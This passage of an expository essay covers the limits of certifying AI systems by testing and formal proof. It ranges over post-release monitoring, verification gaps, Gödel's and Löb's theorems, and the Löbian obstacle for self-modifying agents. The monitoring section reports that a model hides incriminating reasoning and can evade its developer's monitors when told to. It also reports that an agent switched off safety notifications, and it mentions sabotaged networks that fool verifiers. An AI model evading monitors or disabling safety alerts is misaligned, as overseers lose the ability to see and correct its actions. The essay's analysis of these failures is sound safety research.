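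The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope to get suitable queries from records of past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test sets, while deployed models process billions of queries a day.

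### Changes after approval

The third premise of a test certificate is that nobody changes the system after the tests. Language models rarely stay the same for long. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures at launch, so a model with the same name may not be the one that the testers examined. The system around a model can change too. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Tests of a model that answers questions do not cover an agent that acts on its own all day.

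Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a certificate from a test period cannot guarantee limits on later behaviour that depends on the certification itself. The usual reply is that observation must continue after approval and that approval must be revocable.

A monitor could apply the sequential test from the section on statistical testing in reverse. It starts with a score of 1 on the day of release, multiplies it by 10 after each violation and by 0.99/0.999 after each correct use, and raises an alarm at 20. If the violation rate is at most 0.001, as certified, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. If the rate is really 0.01 from the first day, the alarm usually comes at the second or third violation. A change that begins a year later takes longer to detect, because the score will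 have fallen by then. Engineers can restart the score regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Monitoring of this kind can keep a small problem from becoming a large one, but it can't replace prior evidence when the first violation may kill somebody. It also depends on detecting the violations. OpenAI says that it monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, but it also found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than its predecessor, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instruct it to try. In another case that Infobae describes, a user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include safety notifications and switched them off.

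### Four gaps between a proof and a running system

Even a proof that covers every input may establish the wrong property. A controller that always commands 9,000 newtons of braking force obeys the braking rule but keeps the car from moving. Engineers can add a second rule against braking on an empty road, but they can only add rules for problems they have thought of. Some harms are also hard to define exactly. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

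The environment model is the second gap. According to Seshia and colleagues, it may be impossible even to list all the features of rush-hour traffic that matter to a self-driving car. In conventional verification, engineers handle such unknowns by letting the modelled surroundings do anything that might be possible. In traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect this to produce so many false alarms that the verifier becomes useless. They recommend that designers find assumptions about the surroundings that are enough for the proof and that the car can check as it drives. A car can easily check that its speed is at most 15 metres per second, but it may find out whether the road has enough grip only when it brakes.

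Rounding can also prevent a proof from carrying over to the deployed system. Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but chips round them. Suppose a network's last layer adds 9,000 to 1 trillion, then subtracts 1 trillion. In exact arithmetic the result is 9,000 newtons, and the braking rule holds. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 trillion are 65,536 apart, so adding 9,000 changes nothing, and the chip returns zero. If the chip combines the two large numbers first, it returns 9,000.

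An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain such extreme numbers, but a saboteur could put them there. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision and order of a chip's calculations and change their output accordingly, and every verifier they tried was vulnerable. A margin is enough to guard against accidental rounding errors. If the verifier proves a force of at least 9,010 newtons and the rounding errors add up to less than 10 newtons, the rule holds on the chip too. The bound on the errors must cover every order in which the chip may add, and the order can change between runs on a graphics processor.

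The fourth gap comes from the code around the network, which reads the sensors, loads the weights and passes the result to the brakes. If that code mixes up metres and feet, the system can be unsafe even if a proof about the network is correct.

### Where the bugs turned up in verified software

These gaps have left bugs in conventional software that had been formally verified. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs that let several computers work together on shared data. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer connecting the verified code to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification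 tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

The second study tested compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

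One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found errors in an early stage that the proof did not cover. It also found an error caused by the developers' description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers corrected these faults. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent on testing, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. Csmith had found errors in the middle stages of all the other compilers, but it found none in CompCert's.

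In both studies the proved parts held up under hostile testing, which is good news for proof. The studies also show testers where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of their 16 bugs. Three programs and one compiler are a small sample, and none of them is a learned system. But a neural network in a car has the same kind of boundary where it meets the sensor drivers and the brakes, and engineers have no reason to expect fewer bugs there.

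### Dickson's critique and the replies

Dickson uses gaps like these to argue against the programme of guaranteed safe AI. He argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no engineered product comes with a proof of what it will do physically. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that internal bugs would not make its software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

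He considers biological threats harder still. He says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it and a human body precisely over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The necessary measurements are missing too. A team at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly objects that scientists do not know what about 40 per cent of human RNA does, although it welcomes using AI to write formally verified software.

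Dickson also doubts that AI will close the gap in time. He accepts that AI will probably speed up proving, but sees little sign that it will soon supply the models and data. The verifier results from 2026 are consistent with his view on proving but provide little evidence about models and data, since few of them involved a world model.

Dickson's last objection is that people cannot check such a proof as easily as a mathematical one. A buyer can confirm each step of a proof about a DNA synthesiser and still not know whether it describes the machine they received, which might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Users of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that physical guarantees would need intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Relying on the proof therefore requires an assumption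 like the third premise of a test certificate, that the system in use is still the one somebody examined.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one they made. As a critical comment on his essay points out, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body. Their other examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. All these have much simpler specifications than "does no harm".

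The reply is fair, but it leaves part of the problem outside the proof. The proof shows that the synthesiser will not make anything on the list. Biologists have to judge whether the list contains every sequence that could start an epidemic, and a new virus would not be on it. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a program never leaks a password, but would need to know the code of somebody else's database server to prove that the program's ordinary messages never trigger an unknown bug in it.

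Supporters add that developers can design systems with proofs in mind and that the physics is understood well enough. They say the known laws cover everything that happens in ordinary conditions, and that engineers have reliable models of fluids, materials and circuits, tested in many experiments. Critics answer that engineers build most of these models from approximations that suit the application, rather than deriving them from the basic laws. Engineers also, they say, take some of the numbers from measurements and add large margins for whatever the approximations miss.

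A physical guarantee does not require a complete simulation, though Dickson treats one as the only way to get it. The braking proof needs only a lower limit on the deceleration, not a simulation of the rubber in the tyres, just as the proof about the pedestrian needed only an upper limit on walking speed. Such limits can be generous, and they make it possible to prove things about physical systems that cannot be predicted exactly. Dickson is right, though, that somebody has to find out whether the limits are true, and that a proof cannot establish this.

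Observation has to support every premise about the world in a proof. The braking proof assumes that a force of 9,000 newtons slows the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. If 2,995 randomly chosen test stops all reach that figure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one stop in 1,000 falls short. Without other evidence about the brakes and the road, they can promise no more than that about the car, even though the rule for the controller holds without exception. The promise also depends on later roads resembling those in the trial and on the brakes remaining unchanged. Road tests have no bearing on whether the axioms behind the proof are consistent.

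## What Gödel's second theorem forbids a certifier to prove

Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, so a careful certifier would like a proof that the axioms behind a certificate are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such a proof cannot be derived from those axioms alone.

Let T be a consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that proves the basic facts of arithmetic, including enough induction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T), the sentence expressing that no derivation from T ends in 0 = 1.

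PA is strong enough for the theorem to apply, and so is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, on which most mathematicians implicitly rely.

All the conditions matter. An inconsistent T proves every sentence, including Con(T). A system that took every true sentence about numbers as an axiom would prove all those truths, but no program could list its axioms, so nobody could check its proofs. Dan Willard has built consistent systems that prove a version of their own consistency, but they have too little arithmetic to prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Timothy Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, points out that a system's proof of its own consistency would hardly reassure anyone who already doubted the system.

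### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb published a more general theorem that is directly relevant to certificates. The notation □A stands for the arithmetical sentence expressing that some number codes a PA derivation of A. The sentence □A → A then means that if PA proves A, A is true.

> Löb's theorem: if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only when it already proves A, even though mathematicians believe that PA proves only truths.

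The proof needs three facts about □:

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A, because PA can retrace the steps of a program that checks the derivation.
- PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B, because joining two derivations gives a third.
- PA proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact carried out inside PA.

It also needs Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any A, the method gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → A. In words, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A". The proof runs as follows:

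1. Suppose PA proves □A → A.
2. By the construction of L, PA proves L → (□L → A).
3. By the first two facts, PA proves □L → (□□L → □A).
4. By the third fact, PA proves □L → □□L. Together with step 3, this gives □L → □A.
5. Together with step 1, this gives □L → A.
6. PA proves that □L → A is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
7. By the first fact, PA proves □L.
8. Steps 5 and 7 together give a PA proof of A.

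Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is the sentence 0 = 1. Since PA proves that 0 = 1 is false, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is another way of writing Con(PA). If PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. The same proof works for any other theory T that meets Gödel's conditions.

### A program that passes every test

A program called Scan takes a natural number n and decodes it into a list of lines. If the list is a valid PA derivation that ends in 0 = 1, Scan outputs "unsafe". Otherwise, it outputs "safe". Its specification requires it to output "safe" for every n.

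If PA is consistent, Scan passes every test that anyone could run. PA also proves every single pass. On the input 1,000,000, for example, Scan takes a finite number of steps, and PA can follow them one by one to the output "safe". PA therefore proves each sentence in this endless list:

> Scan(0) = "safe", Scan(1) = "safe", Scan(2) = "safe", …

The specification restates Con(PA), the claim that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, so PA does not prove it. PA proves each individual case of the specification but does not prove the general statement that they all hold.

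Adding the opposite sentence, "Scan outputs 'unsafe' for some n", to PA therefore produces a theory that is false but consistent. In the non-standard structures that satisfy this theory, that n is one of the extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, which nobody could type in as an input.

Set theory does prove the specification. All the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, and the rules of logic derive only truths from truths. Since 0 = 1 is false of the natural numbers, PA cannot derive it. Chow notes that axioms much weaker than ZFC are enough for this argument. A certifier who accepts those axioms can certify Scan, but would need other axioms to certify a similar program that looks for contradictions in them.

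### What a certificate has to assume

A certificate that T proves the system safe supports the conclusion "the system is safe" only if T is sound for claims of that kind, meaning that it proves no false ones. For the braking rule, T only needs to be consistent. Suppose T proved the rule, but the controller broke it by returning 4,000 newtons at 12 metres and 9 metres per second. The steps of that computation could be written out as a proof in T that the controller breaks the rule, so T would be inconsistent. The same reasoning works for any universal specification whose individual cases a program can check.

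A consistent theory can still prove a false claim that something will eventually happen. For example, suppose a controller runs Scan on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and brakes when Scan outputs "unsafe". The false but consistent theory above proves that this controller will eventually brake, but if PA is consistent, the controller never does. A deadline solves this problem, because a program can check whether the controller brakes within a billion steps.

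Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove in general that what it proves is true, even about braking. Let A be the sentence "a controller that always returns a force of zero obeys the braking rule", and let □A mean that PA proves A. PA proves that A is false. If PA also proved □A → A, it would prove that no proof of A exists. It would then prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including A. Gödel's second theorem rules this out if PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove that it never certifies this controller.

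The soundness of T therefore remains one of the certificate's assumptions. A few eminent mathematicians have doubted it even for PA. Chow recalls that the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected someone would find a contradiction in PA. About a year later, Edward Nelson announced that he had found one in a small part of a system weaker than PA. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao soon spotted a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim. For a braking system, ice on the road is a much more plausible reason for the certificate to fail than an unsound T.

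### Questions with a finite number of cases

Gödel's theorem does not rule out verifying a fixed network whose inputs have finite precision. Testing every input would settle the question in principle, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. If the braking controller satisfies its rule on every input, the complete record of those runs is a proof that can be carried out in PA and in much weaker theories. Incompleteness therefore does not explain why a verifier returns "unknown" on such a network.

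### Gentzen's proof

A certifier who wants a proof of Con(PA) but distrusts infinite sets can use the one Gerhard Gentzen gave in the 1930s. Its assumptions are neither weaker nor stronger than PA. Most of the proof needs only *primitive recursive arithmetic* (PRA), a very restricted system that makes no reference to infinite sets. The rest needs one additional principle about decreasing sequences.

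The principle concerns *ordinals*, which Chow presents as nested lists. The smallest is the empty list, []. Every other ordinal is a list of smaller ordinals in which no entry is larger than the one before it. To compare two lists, find the first place where they differ. The list with the larger entry there is the larger one, and if one list merely continues the other, the longer one is larger. This gives the order

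> [] <  < [[], []] < … < ] < , []] < …

A sequence that goes down from [[[]]] must next reach a list containing only empty lists. That list may have a million entries, and removing them one at a time takes a million more steps. The sequence must end, but its starting point doesn't determine how many steps it takes. Gentzen's principle, in Chow's version, is that if a program outputs a sequence of ordinals that never increases, the sequence eventually stops changing.

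Gentzen used ordinals to show that a certain game always ends. The board holds sentences about numbers, and the player wins once one of them is a simple true statement such as 7 = 2 × 3 + 1. When the player points to a sentence that begins "for every number", the opponent chooses the number. When it begins "for some number", the player chooses. For example, if the sentence is "every number is even or odd" and the opponent chooses 7, the player picks "7 is odd", which means that 7 = 2y + 1 for some y, then chooses 3 for y and wins.

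Gentzen showed how to turn any PA derivation into a winning strategy for its last line, and the principle about ordinals guarantees that the strategy finishes. There is no winning strategy for 0 = 1, because it is false and there are no moves to make, so no PA derivation ends in it.

Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of Con(PA) in PA itself and in any system whose theorems are all theorems of PA. Gentzen's system lacks much of PA's induction but includes one principle that PA cannot prove. (PA can prove the principle for any fixed limit on how deeply the lists are nested, just as it can prove each single pass of Scan.) A sceptic can therefore examine this one principle instead of accepting PA's infinitely many induction axioms. This is Chow's answer to the common objection that any such proof must be circular because Gödel's theorem requires it to assume more than it proves.

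Voevodsky was not convinced, because Gödel's theorem shows that the usual kinds of induction cannot prove the principle. Chow replies that Gentzen did give an inductive argument, one that is unremarkable by ordinary mathematical standards. If a consistency proof could convince us only by using a weaker system than the one it is about, no proof could convince us that PA is consistent. Chow accepts that people can reasonably dispute whether the principle is finitary, but says that anyone who rejects the principle must also give up a good deal of ordinary mathematics.

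### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem causes more trouble for a machine that certifies its own replacement. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose agent A takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. A is considering replacing itself with B, a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same T.

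1. To approve B, A must prove in T that everything B does will be safe.
2. A can prove that B takes an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
3. To conclude that b is safe, A needs a proof in T of "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", and it needs this for every b that B might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence only for actions that T already proves safe.

A would therefore have to find a separate safety proof for every action B might take, which defeats the purpose of building B. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015), in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe a related constraint, the *Vingean principle*. An agent has to reason about a smarter successor in general terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way of doing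 this with proofs, a difficulty researchers call the *Löbian obstacle*. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents would base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but they study agents that do because formal proof is the best available model of abstract reasoning.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and build each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₁₀₀₀ can prove that T₉₉₉ is sound, so it can approve a successor that uses T₉₉₉, which can in turn approve one that uses T₉₉₈, and so on. After 1,000 replacements only PA is left, and the next successor could use only part of PA's axioms. Each new agent may be faster than its predecessor, but it cannot prove some theorems that its predecessor could. Starting with a larger n makes the chain longer, but the designers still fix its length in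 advance.

### Ways round the obstacle

One proposal, "Marcello's waterfall", replaces the finite chain with an infinite one. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, describes two drawbacks. The agent has to modify itself at every step, because it can trust the next agent in the chain but not an exact copy of itself. The original version also leads to a "procrastination paradox". An agent whose goal is to press a button at some point can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor, which does the same, and no agent ever presses it. A modified version, the "consistency waterfall", avoids the paradox.

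Another proposal, *model polymorphism*, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself, but only about future decisions. If the agent sees a copy in the same situation settle on an action after a long calculation, it cannot simply take the same action. Most of these agents also cannot rely on their own notes. If an agent reads in its notebook that it proved A last week, it can conclude that A is provable (□A) but not, in general, that A is true. An agent with a strict safety rule may want to destroy itself because it cannot prove that its future self will be safe.

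Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers forbidding the second agent to do anything except help the first prove theorems. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. This resembles guaranteed safe AI, where a powerful model searches for proofs and a small checker that the model cannot alter accepts or rejects them.

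The 2017 post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a program X that accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, since nothing can lose in fewer steps than itself. If PA is sound, no accepted program ever loses. X cannot lose in its first step, so Y can't lose in one step, so X can't lose in two, so Y can't lose in two, and so on. But X cannot complete this argument in PA, because PA does not prove its own soundness. People outside the system have to supply that premise. James Payor (2025) takes a similar approach in *Working through a small tiling result*, where a program proves that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. He expects the method to be brittle.

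*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead, describing agents that can believe something without believing that they believe it. This removes the counterpart of the third fact about □, so Löb's theorem no longer follows. An agent that acts on PA proofs cannot drop the third fact, because all three facts are theorems about PA.

*Understanding Trust* (Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, 2025) gives up proof as the standard for action. Its agents maximise expected utility instead, and the paper credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The agents are *updateless*, meaning they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation they would face.

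In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. Any plan that involves self-modification is then no better than one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But an agent that has settled every response in advance is not really trusting a later self. In a more realistic version, the agent decides one situation at a time. The first proof for this version assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and go on to try narrower ones. Their results concern stability and not safety, since an agent with harmful goals would have just as little reason to change them.

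Limiting the length of proofs does not avoid Löb's theorem, because Andrew Critch proved a version for bounded proofs in 2019. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives this version from a weaker assumption about how long it takes to check a proof, and applies it to programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program can prove that they will cooperate if a short enough proof of their cooperation exists. For large enough k, the bounded theorem then gives a proof that they will cooperate. Löb's theorem thus helps two programs rely on each other, although it prevents an agent from approving its successor.

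### Gates for self-modifying systems in 2026

The systems that developers build usually judge changes with a test suite or reward model, which acts as a gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else if the proposed programs may be arbitrary. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and scores 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. A new program could run the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, but their proof also constructs a specific program that the gate misjudges.

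Randomness does not help, because if a gate always finishes and is wrong at most a third of the time, a computer can work through all its possible coin flips and take the more probable answer, which gives a perfect gate without randomness. A reliable gate is possible if the list of proposals is finite and each program has a time limit, because the gate can run them all, but its guarantee covers only what happens within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the score within the time limit rises every time while the true score falls. Similarly, if engineers judge a braking controller only on its first hour of driving, every update could make it better in that hour and worse in the second.

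*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces proof with a weaker requirement, approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a working system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine. Its name recalls Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, but the Cambridge system requires no such proof. It searches through many versions of an AI agent and scores them with an evaluator that stays fixed during each phase. At a checkpoint, the system can adopt a new evaluator that does better on examples with trusted answers, and it then discards the old scores. It outperformed earlier self-improving agents at writing and reviewing scientific papers, and at writing and grading Olympiad-level proofs. The Löbian obstacle does not affect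 it, but its successors are only as trustworthy as the examples used to choose its evaluators.

Proof is still practical when it only has to show that a change preserves a particular property. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), a program may alter the interpreter that runs it only if it supplies a proof, checkable in Lean, that the change is a *conservative extension*, which adds new behaviour and leaves the old behaviour as it was. One accepted change lets a number act as multiplication by that number, so (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result. It can revise its own acceptance rules, but each revision must pass another check one level up, and Lean's proof checker remains outside the system's control.

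### How proof assistants check themselves

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Only a small part of it, the *kernel*, has to be correct for its answers to be reliable. The kernel's logic must be consistent, and its code must follow that logic. Gödel's second theorem prevents a proof assistant from proving that its own logic is consistent without further assumptions, but doesn't prevent it from proving that the kernel's code follows that logic.

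In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of about 400 lines, to verify HOL Light itself. By Gödel's theorem, HOL Light cannot prove its own logic consistent unless the logic is inconsistent. Harrison therefore added an axiom that provides a very large set, and used it to prove that the full logic is consistent. Without the extra axiom, he proved that the logic is consistent if its axiom of infinity is removed. His proofs covered a detailed model of the kernel but left out its mechanism for introducing definitions. Other researchers later added definitions and, in 2022, presented Candle, a version of HOL Light with a correctness proof that extends down to the machine code.

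Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues did similar work for Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. They wrote a checker for most of Coq's logic and used Coq to prove that the checker accepts only correct proofs. They had to assume *normalisation*, the claim that every computation within the logic eventually ends. Normalisation implies that the logic is consistent, so Coq cannot prove it. Users of the verified checker therefore still have to trust Coq's logic, though they no longer have to trust the checker's code.

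Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add the assumption that certain very large sets exist, which ZFC cannot prove. He has since written a second kernel, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself, and it is fast enough to check all of Lean's main mathematical library. In 2024 he described the proof that Lean4Lean follows Lean's logic as work in progress.

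Known faults in kernels show why their code needs this attention. Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. In 2015, for example, Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found that users could prove a contradiction with a data type that had more than 256 alternatives, because a fast evaluator in the kernel could confuse two of them. The error was in the code rather than the logic, and the developers corrected it. A certifier can guard against such faults by checking the same proof with two independently written kernels. If the logic itself were inconsistent, however, both kernels could correctly accept a proof of a false claim.

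## How far finite checks can support consistency

Nobody has found a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA), although mathematicians have relied on its axioms for more than a century. This is evidence from testing, because each derivation that doesn't end in a contradiction is one passed test of Con(PA), just as each correct response is one passed test of the braking rule.

### The record so far

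Vladimir Voevodsky and Edward Nelson were not persuaded by this record. Chow reports that Nelson still called the consistency of PA "an open problem" after withdrawing his supposed contradiction. Chow imagines a *strict formalist* named Stefan, for whom the problem would always remain open. Stefan can check any formal derivation line by line, but he regards the symbols as meaningless. To him, a proof of Con(PA) in set theory is just a string derived from other strings, and it gives him no reason to conclude anything about what people will derive from PA. He can't dismiss the question either, because PA is inconsistent if its rules can produce a certain string, and he could confirm that they do by checking a short enough derivation.

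Stefan can rely only on experience. Chow's example is a program that searches for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². Other mathematicians know the search is futile because √2 has been proved irrational. Stefan can at most call the claim that it will fail a "well-confirmed mathematical theory", comparable to the physicists' belief that no signal travels faster than light. The consistency of PA could have the same status for him. But he also sees mathematicians repeatedly predict the results of such searches correctly, and he cannot explain their success.

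This kind of confirmation is hard to quantify. The zero-failure bound requires random draws from a known distribution, but mathematicians choose derivations that lead to interesting results. Most of their proofs also need only simple cases of induction, so the record provides less evidence about the complicated cases, which sceptics doubt most. Exhaustive search can cover only very short strings. Checking every string of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, would take 40 trillion years at a billion strings a second.

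Harvey Friedman announced a proof that a contradiction in PA would lead to one in a weak set of basic axioms plus a version of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem. This version states that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has an infinite subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together. Mathematicians use this principle routinely, so their long experience with it is further evidence that PA is consistent. Friedman has not formally published the proof, but Chow points to a textbook by Stephen Simpson that proves the result with a different set of basic axioms.

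### Consistency up to a given length

The *finite consistency statement* Con(PA, n) is the claim that no derivation of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) has length n or less, where length is the number of bits needed to write the derivation down. If PA is consistent, it proves every such statement, because a finite search would settle each one. But a proof that writes out this search would have to cover about 2ⁿ strings. In 1979 Friedman asked whether PA has much shorter proofs of these statements.

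*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2017) reviews bounds on the length of PA proofs of Con(PA, n), the statement that Peano arithmetic (PA) has no proof of a contradiction of n bits or fewer. Friedman proved that the shortest such proof is at least n^ε bits long for some fixed ε > 0. If ε were 1/2, for instance, ruling out contradictions of up to a million bits would take a proof of at least a thousand bits. Pudlák showed in 1986 that the shortest proof is also no longer than some polynomial in n, which is far less than 2ⁿ for large n.

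The proof of the lower bound adapts Gödel's self-referential sentence. Let δ(n) be a sentence that amounts to "δ(n) has no PA proof of length n or less".

1. Suppose δ(n) had a PA proof of length n or less. Then δ(n) would be false, and PA could show this by checking the proof. PA would therefore prove both δ(n) and its negation.
2. If PA is consistent, this cannot happen, so every PA proof of δ(n) is longer than n.
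3. PA can carry out step 1 itself in comparatively few lines. It can therefore derive δ(n) from Con(PA, m), where m is long enough to cover the contradiction in step 1 and grows like a fixed power of n.
4. A proof of Con(PA, m) much shorter than n would give a proof of δ(n) shorter than n, which step 2 rules out. The proof of Con(PA, m) must therefore be nearly as long as n, which is a fixed root of m.

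The upper bound relies on *partial truth definitions*. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical formulas, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity. A derivation of length n contains only formulas up to a certain level. For that level, PA proves that the axioms are true, that the rules of logic preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true, so no derivation of length n can end in 0 = 1. The truth definition gets longer as n grows, and most of Pudlák's work went into showing that PA's whole proof grows only polynomially.

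For some theories, the upper and lower bounds are close. If a theory has finitely many axioms, can code sequences and uses one extra rule of logic, the shortest proof ruling out contradictions of length up to n has a length between n/log²n and n, up to constant factors. The length of the proof therefore grows roughly in proportion to n.

### Certificates that grow and certificates that do not

Gödel's second theorem follows from Friedman's lower bound. Suppose PA proved the universal sentence Con(PA) in 100,000 bits. Substituting a particular n into that sentence would then prove Con(PA, n). The extra length is proportional to the number of digits in n, perhaps a few thousand bits when n is a trillion. But if ε is 1/2, Friedman's bound implies that the shortest proof for that n has at least a million bits. For any other ε and any other length of the original proof, a large enough n leads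 to the same contradiction. Pudlák admits that this is a roundabout proof of Gödel's theorem, but suggests that Friedman's bound could be called the theorem's finite version.

The available kinds of evidence for Con(PA, n) therefore grow at very different rates:

| Evidence that no derivation up to length n ends in a contradiction | Size |
|---|---|
| Checking every string | about 2ⁿ checks |
| Shortest proof in PA | at least n^ε, at most a polynomial in n |
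| Proof in a theory that proves Con(PA), such as set theory | a constant plus a multiple of log n |

The set-theoretic proof gets longer only because larger numbers take more digits to write. Anyone who accepts its stronger axioms can therefore cover derivations of any given length with almost no extra work. Those who accept only PA must find a new, longer proof each time they want to cover longer derivations. Testers of the braking controller are in a similar position if they have neither a proof nor an assumption that makes a finite test set complete, because they must separately test every input they want to be sure of.

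Pudlák, like Chow, sees little use in a theory's proof of its own consistency. He thinks it matters more that, by Gödel's theorem, no single theory proves the consistency of all the others. He conjectures a finite version of this, in which Con(T, n) says that T has no proof of a contradiction of length up to n. For every theory S, there is a consistent theory T such that the shortest S-proofs of Con(T, n) grow faster than any polynomial in n. A stronger conjecture is that this holds whenever T proves the consistency of S. Set theory proves the consistency of PA, so if the stronger conjecture is true, PA has no polynomial-length proofs that set theory is free of contradictions up to length n.

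A theory S can have polynomial-length proofs that a theory T is consistent up to length n, even when T proves more than S. For certain theories S, Pavel Hrubeš constructed a true sentence that S cannot prove, although S has proofs of length polynomial in n that no proof of length n or less derives a contradiction from S plus that sentence.

Nobody expects a proof of either conjecture soon, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Complexity theorists already suspect that, in any proof system, there are neural networks for which no violating input exists but every proof of this is very long. A proof of either conjecture would establish this too, which is a stronger result than P ≠ NP.

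### Artemov's challenge

PA can therefore prove a great deal about its own consistency one piece at a time. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, claims that PA can prove its consistency in full. His preprint *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) began a dispute that he has continued in several later papers. He accepts Gödel's theorem, but denies that the sentence Con(PA) faithfully expresses "PA is consistent".

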